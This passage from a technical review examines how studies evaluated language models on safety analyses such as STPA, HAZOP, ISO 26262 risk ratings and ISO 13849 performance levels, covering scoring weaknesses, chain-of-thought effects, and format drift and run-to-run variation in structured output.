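The 98% figure should be treated with caution because the annotators marked 22 of the 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful in an analysis of aircraft brakes, even though GPT-4o had linked them to hazards from other systems. The prompt included these hazards, which came from the handbook's illustrations of its definitions and involved systems such as a satellite, a surveillance drone and a nuclear power plant. In one of the 22 scenarios, a satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection.

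Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these labels by arguing that a loss scenario may refer to a hazard without referring to an unsafe control action. STPA does allow that, but the hazard still has to belong to the system under analysis. Their own definition counts an entry as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system or its environment. Under that definition the 22 scenarios are incorrect, which leaves 27 of 50, or 54%.

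A strict judge would probably give a lower figure. Another published scenario reads "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity". It concerns an aircraft, but it largely restates the hazard and is unrelated to the brakes.

The unsafe control actions were more relevant, perhaps because each had to name a command from the diagram. None of them was linked to the nuclear hazard. Some were still doubtful, such as the entry that the brake control unit "does not engage Autobrake mode when required". GPT-4o linked this to the hazard of aircraft flying too close together, which wheel brakes do not affect. The entry also doesn't say when Autobrake is required, so a requirement derived from it could not be tested.

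Using a textbook example may also have helped the model, because the handbook is public and GPT-4o may have seen the experts' analysis during training. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge this and say that most of the output differed from the examples in the prompt. So the model did not simply copy those examples, but it could still have drawn on other pages of the handbook or on the many public analyses that follow it.

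### Task, reference and strictness

In three of these studies the same output can be scored by two rules. The model and the prompt stay the same within each pair, so they cannot explain the difference:

| Output | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers about water heaters, Diemert and Weber | At least one useful word in the answer | 64% of answers |
| The same answers | The word itself is correct and useful | 35% of words |
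| HAZOP worksheets, Lee and colleagues | Similar to the expert worksheet | F1 above 86% |
| The same worksheets | The scenario is valid in meaning | 19–37% of scenarios |
| Loss scenarios for aircraft brakes, Raeisdanaei and colleagues | The annotators called it correct and useful | 98% of scenarios |
| The same scenarios | It also concerns a hazard of the system | 54% of scenarios |

The tasks also differ in difficulty. In the satellite session, ChatGPT had to identify a whole system's hazards from little more than its name and the handbook. For the aircraft brakes, GPT-4o received the hazards and control loops and had to combine them into entries of a known form. Engineers can reasonably expect fewer errors when a model fills in the later tables of an STPA than when it starts the analysis.

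The effect of system complexity is less clear. Diemert and Weber found more errors as the water heater gained parts. Qi and colleagues asked about 54 control actions in simple, medium and complex versions of their two systems. They found no significant difference among the versions in the number or proportion of correct answers, but only five of the 54 actions belonged to the simple versions, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

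An expert reference can lack detail or be wrong. One entry in the published emergency-brake analysis reads "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard" and gives no driving situation, so finding everything in such a list doesn't show much. When Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which hazards could lead to which losses in the handbook's radiotherapy example, it proposed eight links, only four of which were in the handbook. But at least one of the links counted as errors was correct. It connected unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient with physical injury to a patient or non-patient, a link the experts had left out.

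Whether a hazard counts as an error also depends on the limits set by the system description. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events apart from overheated water. In earlier trials without that sentence, it raised others, such as water freezing in the tank. A judge who follows the description would reject the freezing hazard as irrelevant, but an engineer responsible for a real heater might find it useful.

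Siddique argues that safety analysis has no single correct answer, because experienced engineers divide up the same system in different ways and the seriousness of a failure depends on where the product is used. This is a good reason to use several judges and publish their disagreements. But some entries are wrong regardless of who judges them, such as a satellite fault in an analysis of aircraft brakes.

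Most of the percentages also ignore what the model left out. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) judged completeness as well as relevance and compliance with safety principles. Seldon used descriptions of real systems to compare the models' hazard analyses, safety goals and functional safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. Seldon concluded that models can improve documentation, traceability and the transfer of knowledge, but should support engineers, not replace them.

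The other studies give detailed error counts only for hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios, so these counts are a poor guide to how often a generated requirement is wrong.

### Results from older models

Developers have since replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, the 2023 and 2024 versions of ChatGPT, and the versions of Llama and Gemini used in these studies. Newer models may well make fewer of the same mistakes, so projects should not treat the percentages as error rates for a model they adopt now. The weaknesses in the scoring do not depend on the model, and they may matter more as models write better, because more drafts will resemble an expert's work whether or not their content is right.

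Newer systems can also produce far more material for experts to check. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote a HAZOP for an ammonia plant containing 67 deviations, 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 recommended actions. The agents labelled every entry as a proposal. No HAZOP team had met to review the entries when the paper appeared in November 2026, so these counts don't measure the draft's quality.

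Wu and colleagues tested nine models on car hazards in 2026 and found that the descriptions were often plausible but left out critical details of the driving situation. For example, a description of lost braking that omits the car's speed or the slope of the road can leave an engineer with too little information to rate the danger.

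## Errors in risk ratings

A risk rating is a single value from a short list, so it allows less variation than a hazard description, which engineers can correctly word in different ways. In ISO 26262, engineers judge severity, exposure and controllability, and a fixed table determines the ASIL from those ratings, so one wrong judgement can change the ASIL. Excluding zero ratings, there are 12 combinations of severity and exposure. For each combination, an analyst can confuse controllability ratings C1 with C2 or C2 with C3, and 15 of these 24 possible confusions change the ASIL.

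The definitions are also easy to misread. Exposure measures how often drivers are in a situation, regardless of how often the fault occurs. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard's scale. E1 is a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, E2 a few times a year, E3 once a month or more, and E4 on almost every drive. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) instead defines exposure as the likelihood of the hazard itself, and calls E2 a medium probability where the standard calls it low. A prompt with that definition could lead a model to give night driving a low exposure rating because headlights rarely fail.

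Experts who know the definitions still disagree on risk ratings. Khastgir and colleagues attribute this to experts' different assumptions, and note that the same person may rate an event differently on another day. Carmakers also have a reason to prefer low levels, which cost less to develop for. In a workshop with international experts, written rules for severity and controllability reduced the variation, but the experts fell back on personal interpretation wherever the rules had gaps.

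The spread can be larger in FMEA, where analysts often multiply scores for severity, occurrence and detection into one number. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy, cites a case in which experienced assessors' results differed by a factor of ten. Moderate disagreements on each score can produce a gap of about that size, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27 and 6 × 6 × 7 is 252. A fair test of a model therefore needs ratings that several experts have reviewed.

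### Nine models on industrial car hazards

Wu and colleagues built such a test, the SAFARI benchmark. Its 3,000 cases come from workshops in which certified engineers rated hazards for industrial projects. Two engineers then reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The reviewers were checking existing ratings instead of choosing their own, so the 90% is not the score a new team of experts would get.

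Every case concerns the same malfunction, unintended drive force or torque. The driving situation varies in manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, speeds, distance, other road user, and whether there is a driver. This design tests whether a model can judge how the situation affects risk, but not how well it rates brake, steering or lighting faults.

The researchers tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases. Each prompt described the required fields and included three completed cases, which software retrieved from a separate set of 1,600. A second version of the prompt used the same three cases but asked the model to write out its causal reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The researchers did not test a zero-shot version, so the results cannot show what effect the three examples had.

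The main measure was macro-F1, which averages a per-category accuracy score, F1, so that rare categories count as much as common ones. If experts rate 70 of 100 events QM and 10 each A, B and C, a program that always answers QM has an accuracy of 70%, even though it is useless for telling the levels apart. Its F1 score is 0.82 for QM and zero for each of the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is only 0.82/4 ≈ 0.21.

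As a further comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a few simple rules that need no language model:

- **Severity** is S3 if the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist. Otherwise it depends on the difference in speed: S3 from 30 km/h, S2 from 15 km/h, S1 for anything smaller and S0 for none.
- **Exposure** is E4 on urban roads and highways and E3 in car parks, minus one step in bad weather or poor visibility.
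- **Controllability** is C2 if there is no driver or the other road user is within a set safe distance, and C0 otherwise.

The table gives macro-F1 scores for the final level and for controllability, with and without chain-of-thought (CoT):

| Model | ASIL | ASIL, CoT | Controllability | Controllability, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.122 | 0.216 | 0.058 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.260 | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.049 |
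| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.259 | 0.202 | 0.169 | 0.067 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.238 | 0.155 | 0.171 | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.217 | 0.178 | 0.172 | 0.064 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.127 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.103 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.164 | 0.182 | 0.087 | 0.076 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.061 |
| Simple rules | 0.171 | – | 0.145 | – |

The best ASIL score was only 0.261, and the simple rules scored 0.171. Of the 18 combinations of nine models and two prompts, the rules beat 5 on ASIL, 12 on severity and 13 on controllability, even though the rules can never produce C1 or C3. They scored lower than every combination on exposure. Disagreement among experts could explain some of the models' errors, but it is unlikely to explain why so many scored lower than a rule that uses only two facts.

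### Chain-of-thought and missed integrity levels

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the severity and controllability scores of all nine models, leaving them all below the simple rules on both. On controllability, every model's macro-F1 was then below 0.1, which is worse than always choosing the experts' most common level. With four levels, the most common one must cover at least a quarter of the cases. Always choosing it would therefore give an F1 of at least 0.4 for that level and zero for the other three, for a macro-F1 of at least 0.1.

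The effect on safety shows most clearly in the events that experts placed at ASIL A, B or C and the models placed at QM. Pooled over the nine models, the rates were:

| Experts' level | Rated QM without CoT | Rated QM with CoT |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 14.9% | 41.0% |
| C only, the highest in the data | 10.8% | 39.2% |

Accuracy alone would have hidden part of this damage. QM was the most common level in the data, so a model that answers QM more often can gain more correct answers on harmless events than it loses on dangerous ones. With chain-of-thought, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 44.6%, while its macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202. A team that compared only accuracy would have picked the chain-of-thought prompt, even though its errors were spread less evenly across the levels.

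Chain-of-thought did reduce the average error in the time within which the car must deal with the fault, for eight of the nine models. It almost halved the error for Qwen3.5-122B, whose ASIL macro-F1 also rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may suit estimates of time better than choices between categories, but they did not test this explanation. Some of these models also reason internally before they answer, so the comparison measures the effect of asking for visible reasoning rather than the effect of reasoning itself.

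Models have underrated risks in cybersecurity too. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated 18 scenarios lower on average than senior and specialist security staff did. But the senior group also gave higher ratings than the human participants as a whole, so some of the gap may arise because experienced staff are more cautious.

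### An intersection rated D instead of B

Not every error makes the risk look smaller. In one SAFARI case, a car is slowing down towards an urban intersection at 40 km/h when it produces unintended drive force. A pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 m ahead. The experts and the model agreed on two ratings out of three:

| | E | S | C | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | E4 | S3 | C1 | 8 | B |
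| Model | E4 | S3 | C3 | 10 | D |

The model treated the event as nearly impossible to control. Wu and colleagues think it concentrated on how bad a collision would be and overlooked the driver's chance to prevent one. A rough calculation supports the experts. At 40 km/h the car travels 11.1 m each second. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, needs

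11.1 + 11.1²/(2 × 7) ≈ 20 m

to stop. That leaves 13 m to spare, although the unintended drive force would use up some of it.

The simple rules might also have got this case wrong, in the opposite direction. Another case in the benchmark, at the same speed, describes 33 m as more than the safe distance. If that holds here, the rules give C0, and the event's rating falls to QM.

An unnecessary ASIL D costs money. For example, according to Khastgir and colleagues, the standard highly recommends fault injection tests, in which engineers deliberately cause faults, for software units at D but only recommends them at B. A false QM is more dangerous because people may never look at the event again. The two errors also call for different checks, since a development team has good reason to question an ASIL D it has to meet but no reason to question a QM.

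### Details missing from the input

Wu and colleagues conclude that models are much better at describing hazards than at rating them. Their scores only partly support this. Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored each description against the experts' version from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. Without chain-of-thought, all nine models scored above 0.95 for naming the persons at risk, which is fairly easy because the input already states who the other road user is.

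No model scored above 0.200 for hazard logic, which covers the chain of causes and its fit with the driving situation. If the rescaling turned a mark of 1 into 0 and a mark of 5 into 1, a score of 0.200 is an average mark of 1.8 out of 5. GPT-5.4-mini's overall average of 0.598 combines 0.971 for persons at risk, 0.626 for physical consequences and 0.197 for hazard logic. Averaging these scores can make a weak account of how an accident happens look acceptable.

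The low marks may partly reflect a strict judge. On a sample of 180 outputs, the judge's marks correlated well with those of certified engineers, at 0.81 or higher on the main measure. But correlation only shows whether two judges rank the outputs similarly, so a judge who always gave two points less than the engineers would still correlate perfectly with them.

The experts' descriptions may also contain facts that the models never received. In the researchers' example of omission, the printed input gives an urban road, a car at 40 km/h, another car ahead at 20 km/h, and a gap of 33 m. The expert wrote that the first car was travelling downhill. The model wrote that it was on a straight road and left out the gap. Only the missing gap is clearly an omission. The printed input does not include a slope, and the benchmark has no separate field for one, though the road layout field could include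 it. The printed input does not describe the road as straight either, so that detail may be a small hallucination.

If many expert descriptions add facts that are absent from the input, even a perfect model would get low marks for hazard logic. Such additions could also affect the ratings, because a slope makes a car harder to stop and the experts may have considered it. Anyone who uses the benchmark to choose a model should first check how often the reference contains them. A project can run the same check on its own examples before blaming a model for an omission.

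### Performance levels for machinery

Machine builders use a simpler scheme with only two choices per rating. ISO 13849-1 gives each safety function, such as stopping a press when someone opens its guard, a required performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). Three ratings determine the level:

- **Severity:** S1 is a slight injury that normally heals, and S2 is a serious, lasting injury or death.
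- **Frequency:** F1 is rare or short exposure to the danger, and F2 is frequent or long exposure. Someone who enters the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes counts as F2.
- **Avoidance:** P1 means a person can avoid the harm under certain conditions, and P2 means they hardly can.

| | F1, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P1 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | a | b | b | c |
| S2 | c | d | d | e |

Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, asked the free version of ChatGPT to analyse four machines and compared its levels with those in a published expert report. A second prompt then listed protective measures and asked ChatGPT to assess the risks again. Some of the results were:

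| Danger or safety function | Expert report | First answer | After second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorised gate crushes a person | c | d | c |
| Weaving machine crushes fingers | d | d | d |
| Transport vehicle hits a worker | d | d | c |
| Printing press runs only slowly while its guard is open | d | d | c |

After the second prompt, ChatGPT corrected one required level but changed two correct ones to wrong ones. The prompt made this mistake likely by adding protective functions. The required level states how dependable such a function must be, so adding the function does not lower that level. Even the corrected level may have been right for the wrong reason. The expert report gives the gate a c because people can normally step clear, whereas ChatGPT lowered its answer after the prompt mentioned edges that stop the gate on contact.

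Iyenghar reports complete agreement with the expert report after human review, but this was guaranteed because the review consisted of correcting the output until it matched. A new machine would have no published report to correct the output against.

In a conference study the same year, Iyenghar included the zero-shot comparison that SAFARI lacks. Accuracy rose from 24.2% with a zero-shot prompt to 75.8% when software added similar solved hazards from a database. Telling the model to act as an expert gave 25.8%, and combining this with the solved hazards brought no further benefit. With five levels to choose from, random guessing would be right about 20% of the time, so the zero-shot prompt was barely better than chance. The size of the gain should be read with some caution, because a retrieved case could closely resemble the one under test. The hazards came from a collection of 7,800 that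 a program had generated by combining a limited set of fields.

A larger follow-up tested six reasoning models from 2025 and six kinds of prompt on two sets of 100 hazards. The first set used the standard's own phrases, such as "frequent-to-continuous" exposure, so each description practically stated its three ratings. A safety engineer wrote the second set in everyday workshop language that only implied the ratings, for example "hands inside a nip area during setup". "Rules" in the table means the prompt included the definitions of S, F and P and the table that combines them.

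| Prompt | Standard phrases | Workshop language |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Weakest overall; 45% for o3-mini | About 55–60% for several models |
| Rules | At least 99% for all six models | Best, or close to best, for most models |
| CoT | From 40% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 99% (GPT-5 mini) | Sometimes close to rules, but less stable |
| CoT and rules | High, but below rules alone | Rarely better than rules alone |
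| Rules and retrieved hazards | Near 100% | Above 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, about 72% for DeepSeek Reasoner |
| CoT, rules and retrieved hazards | Near 100%, except for o3-mini | Better for o3-mini, worse for Claude Opus 4.1 |

The near-perfect scores in the middle column reflect an easy task, since the model only has to look up the answer when a description states all three ratings and the prompt contains the table. The workshop descriptions are closer to real work, but one engineer wrote them all, and with 100 hazards each answer changes the score by one percentage point. Their labels also had no second opinion, unlike those of the SAFARI cases.

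On the workshop descriptions, adding chain-of-thought to the rules and retrieved hazards turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones and 11 wrong answers into correct ones across the six models. Eight of the 19 new errors came from Claude Opus 4.1, and six of the 11 corrections came from o3-mini, so a project cannot assume that a prompt that helps one model will help another. Chain-of-thought also increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's time per hazard from 4 seconds to about 78 seconds.

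Most of the new errors arose because a retrieved hazard contained the phrase "scarcely possible", which led the model to change avoidance from P1 to P2 for the hazard under test. In one case involving splashes of liquid metal, several models rated avoidance as P2 on the grounds that workers do not always wear protective equipment, which raised the level from d to e. Under ISO 13849-1, avoidance depends on features of the task, such as the speed of the machine and the warning a person gets, not on whether people follow the rules on protective equipment. Less often, words like "continuous" in a retrieved hazard led models to change frequency from F1 to F2.

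These errors raised the level, while chain-of-thought prompting in SAFARI often lowered it to QM. The direction of the error depends on the task and the prompt, so a fixed correction, such as moving every rating up one step, would not work. A project would have to measure the direction on its own cases.

### Computing the level in ordinary code

Claude Opus 4.1's 40% score with chain-of-thought came from hazards whose descriptions practically stated the ratings. The prompt included instructions to work through severity, frequency and avoidance, but not the table that combines them. A few lines of code apply that table without error and with almost no computation, and an engineer can test all eight combinations in a minute. The ASIL table is larger but just as easy to program.

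The written reasoning of o3-mini gives another reason to compute the level in code instead of leaving this step to the model. For an electrical hazard, o3-mini chose S2, F1 and P1 and correctly concluded level c. For a noise hazard, it chose the same three ratings but concluded d. The test counted this answer as right because it matched the reference level, even though it contradicts the table. Code would have returned c, and the mismatch with the reference would have shown that at least one of the three ratings was wrong.

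Two wrong ratings can also cancel out. If the correct car ratings are S3, E4 and C1 and a model gives S3, E3 and C2, both sets produce ASIL B. Reviewers who compare only the final level will approve a record that understates how often the situation arises and how well drivers can cope. It is therefore better to use an output template in which the model gives each rating with its reason, and to calculate the level in code.

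Using code to determine the ASIL does not improve the severity, exposure and controllability ratings it is based on. Wu and colleagues already applied the same fixed table to every model's ratings, so all the ASIL errors in their results came from errors in those ratings.

A program can still help a reviewer decide which ratings to check first, by computing what the level would be if each rating were one step higher or lower. For an event at S3 and E4, every step in controllability changes the level, so that rating needs a careful check. An event at S1 and E2 is QM whether its controllability is C1, C2 or C3, so it is more useful to check whether the severity and exposure are really that low.

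## Format drift and variation between runs

Code that calculates an ASIL from severity, exposure and controllability works only if it finds all three ratings in the expected fields. When the format drifts, the import may stop with an error, which takes someone a few minutes to fix. It may also finish without an error but omit a hazard.

### Kinds of drift

These invented examples come from a brake analysis:

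| Drift | The template requires | The model writes | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or extra field | S, E and C | S, E and "Risk: high" | The code cannot calculate the ASIL |
| Prose around the table | Only the table | "Here is your hazard table:" and then the table | The import fails |
| Changed rating scale | Severity from S0 to S3 | Severity 8, as in an FMEA | The code rejects or misreads the rating |
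| Renamed component | Brake control module | Braking ECU | The software counts two components |
| Broken link | The requirement names its hazard, H-3 | The requirement names H-7, which does not exist | H-3 seems to have no requirement |
| Lapse from the sentence pattern | "The brake control module shall not increase pressure when…" | "Unwanted pressure should be avoided" | No component has to meet the requirement |

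A program can easily detect a missing field or a severity of 8, but a renamed component is harder to detect because the car might have a second control unit with that name.

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, counted format errors in 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, including retries. The tasks were questions about Wikipedia articles and company finances. The prompts asked for JSON, a text format that labels each value with a field name, and set out the required fields, values and lengths. Checking software rejected 1,126 attempts, or 28%:

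| Main fault | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around the JSON | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text too long or too short for its field | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| A copy of the template's definition instead of a completed answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other unreadable JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

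A code fence is a pair of marker lines that make a chat program display the text between them as code. Removing the fence is easy, but only 327 of the 681 fenced answers then passed the check. The other 354 also broke another rule, usually a length limit, although the original error message listed only unreadable JSON. A team that counts every removed fence as a repair would therefore overestimate how many answers it has fixed.

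The overall rate is also a poor estimate of any particular model's rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures, and the other eight models together failed in 9.3% of attempts. Verma did not check whether identifiers in later steps matched those in earlier ones, so the counts leave out any broken links between a requirement and its hazard.

### How a hazard disappears

In the brake study, experts rated a car that does not respond to hard braking S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. Suppose a model gives the same ratings but labels the last field "Controllability" instead of "C". A hypothetical import program could process the row like this:

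1. The program reads the row without an error, because it is still valid JSON.
2. It finds no field called "C". The programmer made this field optional so that engineers could leave it open in early drafts, and the program fills the gap with its default value, 0.
3. It ignores "Controllability", since the template has no field with that name. Pydantic, the checking software in Verma's study, also ignores extra fields by default.
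4. It calculates the level from S3, E4 and C0. A zero in any rating gives QM.
5. It sends every event rated A to D to the engineers who write safety goals. This event is not among them.

No step produces an error message, and the model's original answer contains the correct rating. Counting the rows would not reveal the problem, because the row is still in the database, rated QM. The program would have caught the problem if it had rejected unknown field names or stored a missing rating as "not rated" instead of 0.

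Code that repairs faulty JSON creates a similar risk. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, lists missing commas, unescaped quotation marks, truncated output and invented field names as common faults. It warns that repair code can silently accept changes in the format. For example, if an answer breaks off after row 18 of a 20-row hazard table, repair code could close the open brackets and return a valid table without the last two hazards.

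### Why the format changes

Sampling is the simplest cause of variation between runs. It may produce "brake control module" in one run and "brake controller" in the next. A lower temperature reduces this variation, but not every model offers the setting. The GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all rejected the temperature setting in Verma's tests.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests from many users together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference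 can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts on two small models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and warns that a fixed temperature does not guarantee identical answers.

Long outputs give the format more chances to change. *STaR-DRO* (2026) describes gradual departure from the template over successive entries as a common failure. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) found that models recording a series of facts formatted them inconsistently even while they could see their own earlier entries, and attributes this to a learned habit of paraphrasing. Even rare drift adds up over a long table. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of drifting, a table of the 159 unsafe commands recorded in the brake study would have only a 0.99¹⁵⁹ ≈ 0.20 probability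 of staying consistent. In practice, a model that has switched to "control unit" may keep using it, which makes the drift easier to spot but affects more rows. Drift also occurs in long conversations. In the satellite session, ChatGPT stopped following rules it had applied earlier.

A model can also reach its token limit before it finishes an answer. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, gave eleven models the same task with a limit of 1,500 tokens and then 8,000. Eight models hit the lower limit and returned invalid JSON, but all eight returned valid JSON with the higher limit. Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, which can use up part of the limit.

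Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Sarkar points out that a user who sees different answers in March and June cannot easily tell whether the model has changed or its answers simply vary from run to run. Providers also withdraw models. Four of the eight that Sarkar ranked were gone within ten weeks of the measurements, so nobody can repeat that part of the study. This matters for a hazard analysis, which may need updating years after the first draft. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) recommends that analyses of human error in nuclear plants record the versions of the model and its instructions, along with the source documents and the reviewers' changes. A later reviewer can then see what produced the draft, even if the model no longer exists.

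Finally, the format instructions may conflict. A prompt might ask for severity from 1 to 10 while the description attached to the severity field says S0 to S3. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) tested such conflicts and found that the relative influence of the prompt and the field descriptions on the output varied by model. Changing the model could therefore change the rating scale, even if nobody edits the prompt.

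A template's rules can also exclude a sensible answer. One of Verma's templates required identifiers to begin with a letter but had no rule for adapting names that don't, and a GPT-5.6 model broke the requirement by returning "888_7th_avenue" for a street address. A project whose valve numbers begin with a digit would have the same problem, and the right fix would be to change the template.

### Four measures on five rows

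The next example is also invented. A template requires four fields per row: the hazard, S, E and C. The model returns each row as a separate piece of JSON, and the project runs the same prompt twice:

| Hazard | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| No response to braking | S3, E4, C3 | S3, E4, C3 |
| Unintended deceleration | S2, E4, C2 | S2, E4, C3 |
| Unintended sideways motion | S3, E3, "hard to control" | S3, E3, C3 |
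| Car rolls the wrong way on a hill | S2, no E, C1 | Row absent |
| Weak braking | S3, E3, C2, but a missing quotation mark makes the row unreadable | S3, E3, C2 |
| Brake lights stay off | Row absent | S2, E4, C2 |

The *parse rate* is the share of rows that software can read. *Field completeness* is the share of required fields that are present. The *share of allowed values* covers only fields with a fixed list of values, which here are the three ratings. For the five rows of the first run:

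| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | 4 of 5 rows | 80% |
| Field completeness, readable rows | 15 of 16 fields | 94% |
| Field completeness, all rows | 15 of 20 fields | 75% |
| Allowed values, ratings the software found | 10 of 11 | 91% |
| Allowed values, all required ratings | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Rows with no format fault | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Percentages calculated only from readable rows look better because they leave out the worst rows. A project should therefore state what it divided by and also report the share of rows with no fault. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict rule that gives an answer zero for completeness and accuracy if it is unreadable or breaks the template.

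For agreement between runs, a common measure is the Jaccard index. If *A* and *B* are the sets of items from two runs, it is

*J* = (items in both *A* and *B*) / (items in *A* or *B* or both)

With more than two runs, the usual figure is the average over all pairs. The result depends on what counts as an item:

| What the project compares | Shared | Total | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards, including the unreadable row | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
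| Hazards in readable rows | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Hazards with all their ratings, in readable rows | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |

One missing quotation mark lowers the agreement from 0.67 to 0.50, even though both runs listed weak braking. A low score can come from a format fault, a different choice of hazards or different ratings, so engineers have to check the rows to find out which.

None of these measures shows whether the ratings are right. Suppose experts read "hard to control" as C3 and accept everything in the first run except the C2 rating for unintended deceleration. Three of the five rows then have the right content: no response to braking, unintended sideways motion and weak braking. Only the row for no response to braking is also well formed, so 20% of the rows are both right and usable.

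*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, which multiplies accuracy by validity. The two have to be multiplied row by row, because multiplying the overall rates gives the wrong figure here (0.60 × 0.40 = 24%). *The Constraint Tax* (2026) recommends also tracking answers that are valid but wrong. The row for unintended deceleration is one such answer, and nothing in its format would alert a reviewer to the error.

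### Valid answers with different content

Current models often score far higher on format than on content. Singh and colleagues asked 21 models to extract facts from Wikipedia text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts into a given JSON template. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, followed the template in 99.3% of cases, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and 46.9% of its answers matched the reference completely. The highest share of correct values was 83.0% for Wikipedia text, 67.2% for scanned documents and 23.7% for meeting transcripts.

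The scoring was strict: "United States" scored zero where the reference had "American", and correct items in a different order also lost points. One of the models, Interfaze-Beta, appears to come from the researchers' own company, although it ranked only sixth. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat valid JSON as evidence of correct facts.

Sarkar measured how much repeated answers agree by having eight open models list the rules and conditions in prompts written for other AI systems, a task similar to listing the requirements in a specification. Labels in the text already marked most of the items, so the models mainly had to copy them. The average Jaccard index still ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, depending on the model. Only 28% of model-prompt combinations gave the same set of items in every run. Larger models were not always more consistent. On 18 shared prompts, the 120-billion-parameter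 version of gpt-oss scored 0.39 and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.77.

On real documents without such labels, eleven models averaged only 0.22. Ignoring differences in prefixes and punctuation, but not synonyms, raised this to just 0.25. Of the differences Sarkar classified in the labelled texts, 49% involved the number or type of items, 31% involved details such as an item's category, and only 19% involved the labels alone. If hazard tables vary in the same way, software that matches differently worded hazards would remove only a small part of the variation.

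Repeated runs of an analysis can also reach different conclusions even when every run is valid. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models to analyse 12 years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models wrote code to combine the records, identify reappointments and estimate how the reappointment rate varied with the number of appointments. Each model ran ten times under every combination of two prompting methods and four temperature settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

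Almost all the output files had the required columns, data types and ranges, but the estimated effect differed in size and even direction between runs, including runs at temperature zero. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding of no statistically significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. Much of the variation came from choices that the instructions left open, such as how to sort records and handle missing values. A HARA prompt that does not specify how alert the driver is leaves a similar choice open, so two runs could give different controllability ratings in tables that both follow the required format.

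Splitting the task into steps did not make the runs more reliable. Gemini Flash 3 completed every run when one prompt covered the whole task, but none when each step had its own prompt, because its code for the second step handled the file paths incorrectly. Many current agents can read such errors and try again, but Cui and Alexander did not give the models that option.

The newest study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One category covers strict formatting instructions and instructions about what to avoid. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and with up to four tries they solved every group. But they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a group.

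Some of that drop is expected, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so 85.8% is not an estimate for hazard tables. The drop still matters to a project that plans to run the same prompt on hundreds of hazards, because one successful trial is weak evidence that the whole batch will be right.

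### The same error every time

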